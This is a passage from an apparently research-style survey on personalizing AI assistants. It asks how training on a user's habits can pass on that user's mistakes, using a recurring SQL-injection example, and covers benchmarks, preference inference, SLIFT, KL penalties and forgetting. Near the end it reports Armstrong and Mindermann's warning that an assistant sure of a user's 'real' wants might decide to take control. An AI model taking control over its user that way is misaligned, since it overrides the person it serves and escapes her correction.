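So far we have assumed that these benchmarks at least measure likeness to the user well. Sawant (2026), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, found reasons to doubt this for writing style. He had a language model imitate 50 bloggers in four ways, one of which used no information about the blogger, and scored the 1,000 resulting texts with three measures:

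- LUAR, a model trained to tell whether two sets of texts have the same author
- a language model that checks for five traits of the blogger's style
- a comparison of how often the texts use common words such as "the" and "of"

The three measures barely agreed, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. The model judge gave clearly higher scores to a method that first writes a description of the blogger's style and then follows it. LUAR scores hardly differed between the methods.

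The judge's scores have an obvious problem, which is that the highest-scoring method beat the bloggers' own posts. Its imitations showed 54% of the traits on average, compared with 43% for the real posts. Sawant explains that the judge and the method both start by having a language model list what stands out in someone's writing, so the method aims at the kind of thing the judge checks for. Repeated attempts to make the list for the same blogger also had little overlap.

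LUAR's scores are easier to interpret because they come with two reference points. Posts by the same blogger scored 0.756, and posts by different bloggers scored 0.626. The imitations scored 0.484–0.508, so they were less like the target blogger's posts than a random other blogger's posts were.

Part of this may be because LUAR detects that a machine wrote the text. Sawant replies that LUAR could still match each imitation to its intended blogger when it compared imitations with one another. That shows the imitations captured something personal, but it doesn't rule out that their machine-like style lowered all the scores. The study also used only prompts, and training a model on a blogger's posts might work better. In any case, a developer could get a different winner just by switching measures.

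Model judges also have trouble telling whether an assistant has used a person's history properly. PrefEval, LUNAR and the method compared with LUAR in the blog study all rely on such judges. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges with 403 long conversations, each followed by a good answer and a flawed one. In one example, a user first wants only online options and later accepts a mix of online and in-person ones. A flawed answer might still offer only online options, or ignore both preferences.

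When an answer failed to use information it should have used, people recognized the error 94.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the best model judge. The model judges often detected an error but classified it as the opposite one, using information that didn't apply. Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation helped only slightly.

The recognition rates alone can be misleading. Kimi K2.5 recognized 66.5% of the errors, but it also marked 24.6% of the good answers as faulty. A judge that called every answer too personalized would have rejected every good answer and still recognized 67.7% of the errors, because the scoring accepts either verdict for some errors.

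The PrefEval and LUNAR scores still have some value because their judges' task is easier. PrefEval's judge looks for one particular preference, and LUNAR's gets a list of what a good answer should include. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of their judge's verdicts by hand and found errors in 5%. Liu and colleagues' results are a stronger reason to doubt a judge that has to work out what matters from a user's history.

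They also kept the good and flawed answers equally correct, so that the judges could disagree only about the use of the history. This makes the test clean, but it doesn't show whether a judge would notice a factual error in an answer that suits the user perfectly. A benchmark for inherited mistakes would need judges who notice such errors, unless it had an answer key.

### When the user's own text is the right target

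For matters of taste and voice, there is a good case for scoring an assistant against what the user did. Only the reviewer can say how many stars she would give a blender. Someone who asks for an email in her own voice wants it to sound like her, even if an expert would prefer a more elegant sentence. Salemi and colleagues chose their tasks with this in mind. They describe film tagging as a matter of personal understanding, and headlines as a balance between the article, the readers and the journalist's identity.

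Real texts also have practical advantages. They are plentiful, and they come from people with real habits, unlike a simulated user with a list of five preferences. Researchers don't have to invent an answer key, and they can rerun the same test on a new system years later.

A developer can use LaMP to measure style and a separate test to measure accuracy, but the accuracy test usually runs without the user's data. An assistant could write perfect queries in that test and go back to joining strings once our programmer's notes are in its input. PERG avoids this problem by testing accuracy with the user's preference present.

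The defense is also weaker for texts that mix style and substance. A product review can contain both the reviewer's opinion ("the battery is disappointing") and a claim that is true or false ("the battery lasts two hours"). ROUGE scores both the same way. Exact matching, used in Giagnorio and colleagues' study of code, also doesn't separate style from substance.

### A benchmark for inherited mistakes

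To measure inherited mistakes, a benchmark would need users with known errors, an expert answer key, and separate scores for style and correctness. None of the benchmarks described here has all three. LaMP has real users, but nobody has marked their errors. PERG has an answer key and separate scores, but its users aren't wrong about anything. Nam and colleagues' experiments on wrong answers in a conversation have known errors and correct answers, but they don't measure style or learning over many sessions.

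MemoryBench could be adapted fairly easily to test whether an assistant picks up its users' mistakes. Its simulated users already give feedback on one set of tasks, and the researchers test the assistant on another. The researchers could give some users a wrong answer key for one topic, such as database queries, and score the test with the correct one. The test would need new tasks on the same topic, so that the mistake could carry over.

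Suppose such a benchmark includes our programmer, who always writes SQL keywords in capitals and nearly always joins strings. Three assistants might do as follows on new queries:

| Assistant | Keywords in capitals | Safe queries | Average likeness to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not personalized | 20% | 90% | 15% |
| Copies everything | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Copies only her style | 95% | 95% | 50% |

The last column averages the share of queries with capitals and the share with joined strings. By that measure, the assistant that copies everything scores far higher than the others. The two separate columns show that the third assistant is the best, since it matches her style just as well and almost all its queries are safe.

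As in the tests of copying, the researchers should also count the user's mistake separately from other errors. As a control, they should train a second assistant with a user who has the same style but builds queries safely. If only the first assistant joins strings to build queries, the likely cause is the first user's mistake, not personalization in general.

Finally, some of the simulated users should be right about something unusual. Otherwise an assistant could score perfectly on correctness by ignoring what users know about the work and copying only how they like it to look. A database specialist may have a good reason to insert a table name directly into a query, and an assistant that "corrects" her has also failed.

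## How can a user's preference be told apart from a mistake?

A benchmark's designers can decide in advance that joined strings are a mistake and capital letters are a preference, but our programmer's assistant can observe only that she uses both nearly every time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone can't separate what people want from how well they pursue it, so watching her for longer would not solve the problem.

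### One habit, several explanations

The proof describes a person with two unknowns. The reward function R scores outcomes by how much she wants them. The *planner* p is whatever turns those wants into actions, including her knowledge, her false beliefs and her lapses. Her policy π, which is what she does in each situation, comes from applying the planner to the reward:

```
p(R) = π
```

An observer sees only the user's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can perfectly predict what she would do in any situation. Even then, every possible reward function, or account of what she wants, fits her behavior, because some planner, or way of turning wants into actions, would produce that behavior from it. For example, a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces her actual behavior works with any reward function.

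Here are four explanations of our programmer's behavior:

| What she wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| A site that nobody can break into | Competently, except that she thinks joined strings are safe |
| To do exactly what she does, joined strings included | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that don't depend on what she wants |
| A site that anyone can break into | By acting as if she wanted the opposite, with the same false belief about joined strings |

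All four predict the same queries. The last reverses both the reward and the planner, so the two changes cancel out. In that case, she wants an insecure site, and her strong password is another failure to get it.

When several theories fit the facts, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits can be used to produce π, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The explanation in the second row is hardly longer than the program for π. It adds only a rule that gives a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and a short instruction to choose the action with the highest reward.

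Most of us would believe that she wants a secure site and has a false belief. That explanation also has to specify what she misunderstands and how it affects her choices, so it is probably longer, though the paper argues this rather than proving it. Reversing both signs takes only one more short instruction, so we can't even use simplicity to tell what she wants from its opposite.

Many of the systems described earlier implicitly assume the second explanation. With edit cost, the version she leaves alone counts as the version she wants. Others allow for occasional slips, as B-Pref's noisy teacher does, but not for a mistake that someone makes every time.

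### What breaks the tie

People often agree that a friend has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly sensible behavior. An assistant can't learn these from behavior alone, so developers have to build them in. One such assumption is that people who build banking sites don't want their customers robbed. Another is that a choice made after seeing the consequences reflects someone's wishes better than one made before.

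New evidence can help an assistant tell a preference from a mistake if it already has an assumption about how people act in each case. Suppose a programmer builds queries by joining strings, and the assistant thinks it equally likely that she believes this is safe or that she knows the risk and doesn't mind. If she would join strings 95% of the time in either case, seeing a thousand more of her queries wouldn't help it decide. Then she sees an attack on one of these queries work on her own site, and she rewrites the line. If 90% of people with the false belief would do that, but only 10% of those who already knew the risk, the odds are now 9 to 1 that she was mistaken. However, those two percentages come from an assumption about people in general, not from her log.

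Knowing how someone reasons can also help. In the paper's poker example, Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money, and have worked out from the cards that she probably has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. We could tell which from her reasoning, provided we understood what each step referred to. A programmer who explains her edit with "nobody types quotation marks into a name field" gives her assistant this kind of evidence, which the edit alone does not provide.

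### Sorting feedback by what the task requires

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, use the user's original request to decide what a correction means. Their system, SLIFT, asks whether every good answer to the request would have to satisfy the correction. For a request x and a comment c, the definitions are

```
V(x)    = all fully valid answers to x
V(x; c) = the answers in V(x) that also satisfy c

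Fix:   V(x; c) = V(x)
Spec:  V(x; c) is smaller than V(x) but not empty
Null:  everything else
```

A Fix is a requirement the request already implied. A Spec is an optional refinement that only some valid answers satisfy. Null covers comments that are vague or irrelevant, that conflict with the request, or that make a new request. In the paper's example, correcting a fact is a Fix, asking for a kitchen analogy is a Spec, and asking for an unrelated poem is Null.

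SLIFT works in four steps:

1. A frozen copy of the model splits the user's message into separate points.
2. The same frozen model labels each point Fix, Spec or Null. It sees only the request and that one point.
3. A LoRA adapter called the *Generalist* learns the Fix points as default behavior.
4. A second adapter, the *Specialist*, learns from the Spec points. It reads the request and the Generalist's answer, and either keeps the answer or suggests a change for the Generalist to make.

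Qwen3-8B labeled 19% of the points from real conversations as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. By these labels, most of what users asked for was not needed in every answer.

The Generalist learns by self-distillation, the method that Kleine Buening and colleagues used, but it learns from the Fix points instead of the whole message. At each token of the old answer, training minimizes

```
KL(p_G ‖ p_H) + λ · KL(p_G ‖ p_B)
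```

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. p_G is the Generalist's probabilities for the next token, p_H is the frozen model's when it can see the Fix points, and p_B is the frozen model's when it can't. The second term is a KL penalty that anchors the Generalist to the unmodified model, and λ, its weight, is 0.5. Setting the derivative to zero, as we did for edit cost, shows what the Generalist should learn:

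```
p_G is proportional to  p_H^(2/3) · p_B^(1/3)
```

Suppose the frozen model gives the question mark in a prepared statement a probability of 0.8, but only 0.1 when the requirements include "build the query by joining strings". If there is only one alternative token, the Generalist will settle at about 0.27. The anchor reduces the shift, but the Generalist still learns to prefer joined strings, so most of the protection has to come from the labels.

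Li and colleagues trained the model on MemoryBench's simulated feedback for one test and on 15,000 real interactions for the others. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | MemoryBench | Following instructions (IFEval) | Open-ended answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 82.6 | 44.5 | 62.3 |
| Self-distillation on the whole message | 49.6 | 79.8 | 41.8 | 60.5 |
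| SLIFT, Generalist only | 51.9 | 84.4 | 47.0 | 62.2 |
| SLIFT | 55.9 | 86.4 | 47.7 | 62.2 |

Separating the points in a message seems to matter, because training on whole messages made the model worse on three of the four tests. Kleine Buening and colleagues got better results from that method in their experiments, so the comparison may depend on the data and settings. When Li and colleagues hid the original request from the labeling step, using another model, Ministral3-14B, most of SLIFT's gain on MemoryBench disappeared. This fits the idea that a comment's role depends on the task.

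### A confident but wrong correction

None of these tests included a user who confidently corrects a right answer, and MemoryBench's simulated users mostly know what a good answer looks like. But we can follow our programmer's correction through the definitions. She asks for a query that finds a customer's balance by name, gets a prepared statement, and replies that the query should be a joined string. The result depends on what the frozen model believes:

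| The frozen model's belief | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A valid answer has to resist attack, so no valid answer joins strings | Null | SLIFT learns nothing from her correction |
| Security is optional here, so either kind of query is valid | Spec | The Specialist may suggest joined strings for similar requests |
| Only a joined string will work | Fix | Joined strings become the default |

The last row could happen if she says that her database doesn't support prepared statements and the model believes her.

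SLIFT has some protection against confident users. The labeling step receives a user's point without the rest of her message, and its instructions warn that a request isn't necessarily a requirement. This may help with models that abandon correct answers under criticism, as the chemistry model described earlier did. But a false claim about the database can still be passed on as one of the points, and the frozen model can check it only against its own knowledge.

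The model's knowledge limits SLIFT in two ways. If the model makes the same mistake as the user, SLIFT misses it. If the user is right about something the model has no information on, such as a quirk of her company's database, the model may label a real requirement as optional or ignore it. Li and colleagues had a different model check the labels, and it agreed with 84% of the Fix labels on real conversations and 92% on simulated ones. But two models can make the same error, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels are right.

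SLIFT also isn't designed to learn one person's taste. It trains on many users' feedback, and the Specialist's instructions tell it not to assume preferences that aren't evident in the request or the answer. A personal version could share one Generalist among all users and train a Specialist for each. It might then learn our programmer's use of capital letters without changing anyone else's code, but it would still rely on the frozen model to recognize that joined strings are different from a preference like that.

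### Does it matter to the outcome, and do experts agree?

Developers can also put practical questions to a habit. Each question adds an assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. Here is how three of our programmer's habits might fare:

| | SQL keywords in capitals | Joined strings with customers' names | Inserting a table name from a fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a checkable outcome? | Yes, the code works either way | Yes, the attack succeeds | Yes, the attack fails |
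| Do experts disagree? | Yes, or they don't care | No, they advise against it | No, OWASP allows it |
| Would she endorse it when shown the result? | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Does it persist without time pressure? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it serve her purpose? | It makes no difference | No | Yes |

The strongest evidence of whether a user's habit is a preference or a mistake is an outcome that someone can check, because it doesn't depend on the user's opinion or the assistant's. Outside programming, checking may take years, as it can when doctors plan radiation treatment after prostate surgery. They outline the area where cancer cells may remain, but the tumor is gone, so the scan shows no edge to trace. Five published guidelines define the area differently, and in one small study five specialists' outlines for the same patient ranged from 16 to 69 cubic centimeters.

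In *PSA-Net*, Balagopal, Morgan and colleagues (2021) studied four physicians at one hospital who all used the same guideline. A neural network identified the physician from an outline and its scan 87% of the time, so each had a recognizable style. Before training a system to imitate these styles, the researchers checked whether the styles affected patients. Among 212 patients, followed for a median of 4.3 years, they found no significant difference in recurrence or severe side effects. They then built a network that draws outlines in each physician's style. Its outlines matched the physicians' own 3.4% better on average than a general model's did.

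It is right to check the outcome before copying the habit, but this check could easily have missed a real difference. Suppose the patients were split evenly, and cancer returned in 20% of one physician's patients and 30% of another's. With 53 patients in each group, the comparison would miss that difference nearly four times in five. The physicians also treated different patients, which could have affected the results.

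Balagopal, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Dosimetric impact of physician style variations in contouring CTV*, avoided the second problem by simulating all four styles on the same 50 patients. The styles changed how much radiation nearby organs received, but of the important measures, only the highest dose at any single point went outside clinical limits. This is reassuring about side effects but doesn't show whether the styles would control the cancer equally well.

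Other differences between doctors may be harmful. *Interobserver variability in organ delineation on radiotherapy treatment planning for nasopharyngeal carcinoma* compared outlines drawn by specialists at cancer centers of different tiers. It concluded that the differences could affect the chance of controlling the tumor, and recommended training doctors at smaller centers in the guidelines. An assistant that treated those doctors' outlines as a matter of style could keep repeating their errors.

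Experts disagree, so a habit that departs from one guideline isn't necessarily a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Radiotherapy Contouring and Planning*, four specialists reviewed automatic outlines of lymph nodes, following their own practice rather than a set guideline. Three of them accepted 72–100% of the outlines as they were or with minor edits, while the fourth accepted only 12%. The fourth may have had a different but defensible approach, been wrong, or noticed something the others missed, and we can't determine which from the acceptance rates.

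Experts can also agree on something false, so neither their agreement nor their disagreement shows whether a habit is a preference or a mistake. But a developer could let an assistant adapt freely within the range of expert practice and have it ask for a reason when a user goes outside that range. The developer could also start from the guideline. *Landmark‐based auto‐contouring of clinical target volumes for radiotherapy of nasopharyngeal cancer* describes a system that combines deep learning with written clinical rules, so that its outlines depend less on how individual doctors draw. Two physicians rated 90% of its outlines satisfactory, usually with only minor edits needed.

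### Would people endorse the habit if they saw it?

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) found a problem with asking users whether they want an assistant that works the way they do. In their study, 15 students drove through a simulated city and highway. At a later session, the students rode in self-driving cars with four styles: their own, a more aggressive one, a more defensive one, and another student's. The researchers didn't tell them that one of the styles was theirs, and changed the scenery and smoothed the steering to make their own style harder to recognize.

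Overall, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Yet on each task, 80–93% preferred the style they *thought* was closest to theirs, and 46–67% misidentified their own driving. One student complained that a car left too much room, more than the student would have, when it was copying the student's driving exactly.

A user may sincerely say "work the way I do" while picturing a more flattering version of her habits. An assistant learns more by showing her an example of a habit than by asking her to approve a description of it. The programmer would approve a note about joined strings, but she might answer differently if the assistant typed the attack into her site and showed her every customer's balance.

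The students in the driving study may have wanted one style as drivers and another as passengers, since people who aren't in control of a car tend to prefer lower speeds. The study therefore doesn't show that their own driving was a mistake. The sample was also small, the simulator didn't move, and the preference for more defensive driving was clear on only two of the four tasks. Still, users of assistants change roles in a similar way. Someone who writes blunt emails herself may not want software to send them in her name.

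Whether a user endorses a habit also depends on how the assistant presents it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. An assistant could scare a user out of a good habit by describing an unlikely disaster, or get her to approve a bad one by leaving out the consequences. Her answer is the strongest evidence when she has seen a realistic result and had a chance to object. If our programmer watches the attack and then says that her script runs once on her own laptop, the assistant has learned her preference and the reason for it.

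### Time pressure and purpose

Some habits are shortcuts that people take only when they are busy. If a doctor fixes a certain phrase in draft notes on quiet days but leaves it in on hectic ones, the doctor probably doesn't prefer that phrase. An assistant could compare what the same person does when busy and when not, and give more weight to the unhurried choices.

This test works for slips and shortcuts but not for false beliefs. Our programmer would still join strings if she had a whole afternoon to spare, because she doesn't know that anything is wrong with it. A shortcut can also be what someone wants under the circumstances, since she may prefer a rough answer now to a careful one tomorrow. And a study of people's motives found that quiet periods may not be typical.

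*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) describes software that tries to infer *why* people do things from records of what they do on their computers. The software takes screenshots, and language models turn these into short observations. A model then groups observations that conflict, repeat or seem to share a motive, and writes an explanation for each group. It does this for each day and then across days, and the same observation can support several explanations. One explanation was that a student wanted to engage deeply with academic material but relied on AI when time was short. An assistant that only copied her behavior would do more of her work for her, while one that understood her purpose might protect some time for learning. But the student said several of the explanations were skewed because the software had recorded her activity only during spring break.

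Nine people rated such explanations and plainer statements from an earlier system. On a scale from −3 to 3, the explanations averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about the person, and the plainer statements averaged −0.37. The explanations scored slightly lower for accuracy (1.30 compared with 1.72), but that difference could be due to chance. Twelve other people then rated proposals for how an AI agent could help them. Proposals based on the explanations scored 4.60 out of 7 for meeting the raters' underlying needs, while those based only on the task scored 3.84. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

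People were rating explanations of themselves, so a flattering or plausible one could score well without being true. The ratings also don't measure whether the proposals helped anyone later. Still, purpose is a useful test for our programmer. If she uses strong passwords and keeps her software up to date, she probably cares about security, and joined strings work against that.

The danger is that the model judges a user's behavior by a purpose of its own. Its explanation of one participant's behavior described the time he spent cooking with friends as a problem because it competed with his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that he should cook less. His behavior showed the conflict, but the model added the judgment that research should come first.

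### When the user knows something the model doesn't

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) provides the best evidence against the idea, which the tests so far might suggest, that an assistant should trust its own judgment over a doubtful correction. The study started with answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about software, math and logic. A model wrote four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, using a different type of error for each version: swapping cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, replacing a name with a related one, or reversing a piece of logic. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers, with or without feedback that explained how to fix the error. The study also used 1,000 cases from real conversations.

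These are the shares of cases in which a third model judged that the revision had dealt with the problem:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

Less specific feedback helped too. When it said only that something was wrong, Gemini fixed 90% of the planted errors and Qwen 60%.

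The researchers then looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better, without showing it the feedback. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the stronger model chose the fixed answer in 55% of the cases with planted errors but only 34% of those from real conversations. It could also call a tie, so the remaining cases weren't all votes for the faulty answer.

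In another test, Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of Qwen's revisions. It chose the fixed answer 88% of the time when it had been able to repair the same error without help, but 72% of the time when it had needed feedback. This weakness is a problem for SLIFT and any other system that lets a model decide which corrections to believe, because the model may be most likely to dismiss the corrections that would teach it something new. It could also partly explain why Liu and colleagues found so little benefit from the content of users' complaints, since models graded their results.

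But the study doesn't show how often users are right. The feedback on planted errors was correct by design, because the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback. For the real conversations, the researchers had to separate corrections from preferences before they could measure the value of corrections. They had a model remove feedback that reflected one person's wishes, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, which left 47.9% of the cases.

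A revision of a real answer also counted as a success if it did what the user asked, even if the user was wrong. If our programmer asked for a joined string and got one, that would count. On this data, a human annotator's verdicts agreed only weakly with the model's (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. The results for planted errors are therefore much more reliable.

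How far an assistant should trust itself over its user depends on the subject. Suppose they disagree about a question with two possible answers, and their errors are unrelated. If the assistant is right 90% of the time and the user 70%, the user is right in about 21% of their disagreements. If the user is a specialist in the subject who is right 95% of the time, and the assistant is right 60% of the time, the user is right in about 93% of them. A single rule for overriding users would do badly in one case or the other.

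Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that an assistant that thinks it knows what a user really wants, and sees her acting against it, can conclude that the best way to serve her is to take control. Her behavior can't prove that conclusion wrong, because it fits many different accounts of what she wants. An assistant can often get better evidence before anyone has to decide who should have the final say. With our programmer, it can run both queries against the attack string. With the database specialist, it can ask why she inserts the table name directly, then check that the name comes from a fixed list.

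## How can per-user training be tied to a standard outside the user?

Our programmer's assistant may keep writing joined strings if its training rewards them, even if it can identify them as unsafe. Each time she rewrites a prepared statement as a joined string, training pushes the model back toward her habit. Developers can counter this by keeping the model close to the reference model, starting from what many people do, adding expert examples or test results to the training, or restricting what one user's data can change. Researchers have tried versions of all these methods, but not on users with known bad habits. Most tests measured the model's general ability, its similarity to the user, or its accuracy on questions that the user wasn't wrong about.

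### How much protection does a KL penalty give?

With Misra and colleagues' KL penalty, the ideal model takes the reference model's probability for each response and reduces it according to how much the user would edit that response.

Suppose the reference model writes a prepared statement 90% of the time and a joined string 10% of the time. The programmer always turns the prepared statement into a joined string, and never edits a joined string. To keep the numbers simple, we'll count each rewritten query as a cost of 1 instead of counting tokens. The share of joined strings that the ideal model writes is then

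```
0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 · exp(−1/β))
```

| β (strength of the penalty) | Joined strings |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.46 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 86% |

A developer who wants joined strings to stay fairly rare therefore needs a β of about 1 or more. But the calculation doesn't depend on joined strings being unsafe. Suppose the two forms are SQL keywords in lowercase (90%) and in capitals (10%), and she always changes lowercase to capitals at a cost of 1. The table stays the same. With β at 1, the assistant mostly avoids copying her mistake, but it also writes capitals only 23% of the time, so she has to keep fixing a harmless detail.

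Because edit cost measures only the size of a change, the assistant can even learn her mistake before it learns her style. Rewriting the query to join strings changes about 20 tokens, while capitalizing its three keywords changes 3. If β is 5, the assistant joins strings 86% of the time but capitalizes keywords only 17% of the time.

The penalty works much better if the reference model already strongly favors correct code and has no strong tendency on style. Suppose it joins strings 1% of the time and uses capitals 50% of the time. If each edit lowers the reward by 1 and β is 1, the personalized model joins strings 3% of the time and uses capitals 73% of the time. This is the best case for the penalty, and it may be realistic for errors that models rarely make without personalization. For common errors like SQL injection, the reference model may be less reliable.

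Older evidence also suggests that the penalty limits how far a model moves but doesn't improve the direction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes an experiment that compared a KL penalty with stopping training once the model had moved a certain distance. At the same distance, the model trained with the penalty scored higher on the reward used in training, but no higher on the true reward which that reward was meant to approximate.

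### Which model should be the reference?

An assistant that trains every night needs a rule for choosing its reference model. Developers might use the previous night's model, since it is the latest version and seemed to work. In our example, the odds of a joined string start at 1 to 9, and each round of training with β at 1 multiplies them by about 2.7:

| Rounds of training | Original model as the reference | Latest model as the reference |
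|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 23% | 45% |
| 3 | 23% | 69% |
| 4 | 23% | 86% |

After three rounds, the assistant that resets its reference already joins strings 69% of the time. Each night's change stays within the limit, but resetting the reference moves the limit along with the model, so four rounds with β at 1 have the same effect as one round with β at 0.25.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that training with a KL penalty approximates a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior (what we believe before seeing the evidence) and the reward is the evidence. If the reference stays fixed, each round weighs the programmer's average reaction against the same prior. Resetting the reference each night makes the previous night's result the new prior and then counts the same habit again, so by the fourth night the assistant has treated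 one false belief as four pieces of evidence.

*COPE* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) always compares the model with the original one, as Li and colleagues' SLIFT does with its anchor. Its 256 simulated users share the model's weights, but each has ten vectors of their own that the software places before the text in the model's input. The researchers updated the system after each of 51 interactions per user. Its score for complete, personalized answers rose from 2.36 out of 10 to between 4.58 and 4.74, depending on how often users gave feedback. The updated system did about as well as the original model on tests of general ability. The main experiments didn't include a version with a moving reference, so they don't show how much keeping the reference fixed helped.

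A fixed reference also holds back useful changes. If the programmer's firm moves to a database with different conventions, the penalty will make the assistant slower to adopt them. A reasonable compromise is to reset the reference only after checking the new model against an expert standard.

### Starting from what other people do

A population prior can protect a new user's assistant from learning too much from a few examples. Suppose past users joined strings in about 20% of their queries. A developer could represent this with a Beta(2,8) distribution, which works like ten imaginary earlier queries, two of them with joined strings. The estimate for a particular user is then

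```
(2 + her joined strings) / (10 + all her queries)
```

Before the programmer writes anything, the estimate is 20%. If she joins strings in 18 of her first 20 queries, it rises to 20/30, or 67%. After 180 of her first 200, it is 182/210, or 87%, close to the 90% in her own data. A stronger prior only delays this rise. With Beta(20,80), which works like 100 imaginary queries, the estimate takes 200 real queries, rather than 20, to reach 67%.

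The fixed KL penalty in our example doesn't weaken in this way, because it weighs her *average* edit cost, which is the same after 20 queries as after 200. With β at 1, the assistant therefore still joins strings 23% of the time. A prior that fades is better for a style preference, since the assistant should eventually learn that she likes capitals, but with a mistake it only gives someone more time to notice before the assistant learns it.

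The population may also share the mistake. Suppose past users joined strings 80% of the time, represented by a Beta(8,2) prior. A careful newcomer who joins strings only once in her first ten queries gets an estimate of 9/20, or 45%. The assistant would then suggest unsafe queries to someone who rarely writes them. The developer could avoid this by basing the prior on code reviewed by security experts, though enough of a user's own data would still outweigh that prior.

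Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, built a population prior without any real users. They had language models play 1,000 people going through a week of daily activities, then trained an assistant on the preferences these simulated people expressed. The preferences covered when to interrupt, which goals matter most, how much to do without asking, how to phrase things, and how to adjust to different settings. The assistant then adapts on the user's own device, using simple feedback to make small adjustments to the numbers the model computes as it runs, without changing its weights.

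In a study with 34 people, participants preferred the personalized assistant's responses more often and reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted. These ratings don't show whether its help was correct. Still, the choice of preferences is sensible, because users are usually good judges of when they want help and in what tone. An assistant that learned only these preferences from our programmer would have fewer ways to pick up her joined strings. However, many people in a simulated population could share a misconception if it comes from the language model that plays them.

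### What the model forgets

Training on one person's data can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with that person. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, and LoRA adapters don't prevent it even though they contain few parameters. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for five tasks, such as writing headlines or simplifying text, on four sizes of Qwen2.5. They trained each adapter on 1,000 examples of a single task, then measured general ability with six standard tests.

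They tried to reduce the damage with a KL penalty and with *replay*, which means mixing older material into the new training data. Companies rarely publish the text they trained a model on, so the researchers replayed ordinary web text instead, one passage for each new example. These are averages over all tasks and model sizes:

| Training | Points of general ability lost | Points gained on the new task |
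|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| With replay | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| With a KL penalty (β = 0.01) | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| With both | None | 1.5 |
| With replay and a weaker penalty (β = 0.001) | 2.8 | 2.6 |

The two columns use different scales, and β is not comparable with the values in our example because it applies to a different training goal. Within each column, replay and the penalty work best together. A stronger penalty preserves more of the model's general ability but makes it learn less.

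The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, started with the highest score. With LoRA alone, it lost 20.9 points and fell slightly below the untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters. With both protections, it did not lose any points.

The protections require fairly modest computing resources. Replaying one passage per example doubles the computation needed for training. The KL penalty also requires the reference model's probabilities, but with LoRA the software can get them by running the same model without the adapter, which takes no extra memory.

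A model can also write its own replay data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a tiny model on four tasks in turn, including adding and sorting the digits of numbers. Forgetting was eliminated when the model replayed examples it had generated. In a more realistic test, a KL penalty on the replayed text worked slightly better than training on that text directly. Riemer and colleagues also tried self-generated replay, but their examples weren't varied enough to make much difference.

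*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) offers a possible solution to the problem of variety. Before each update, a frozen copy of the model writes questions and answers for selected entries in a bank of tasks, and the model then trains on these together with the new examples. For Qwen models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, this reduced the drop in performance on other tasks and kept the gains on the new one.

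Self-generated replay still only keeps the assistant close to its own earlier behavior. If the reference model built 10% of its queries by joining strings, about 10% of the queries it writes for replay will be built that way too. Ordinary web text contains too little database code to help much with SQL injection. Our programmer's assistant could probably build every query by joining strings without lowering its score on Riemer and colleagues' six tests.

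An average can also hide losses on the skills that the tests do cover, as *Self-Preservation in Language Models* found. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, looked for such losses in models small enough for a laptop. They trained LoRA adapters on one set of data after another and tracked how far the model's outputs moved on a fixed reference set. This sometimes revealed harmful changes that the task scores had hidden. A developer could include database requests in the reference set and watch for a drift toward joined strings.

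### When useful and harmful learning overlap

Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, found a more specific loss in adapters trained on one user each. Deng compared these adapters with a system that searches the user's history and puts relevant passages in the prompt. For each of 50 synthetic users, Deng asked both systems about facts that were in the history and facts that were not.

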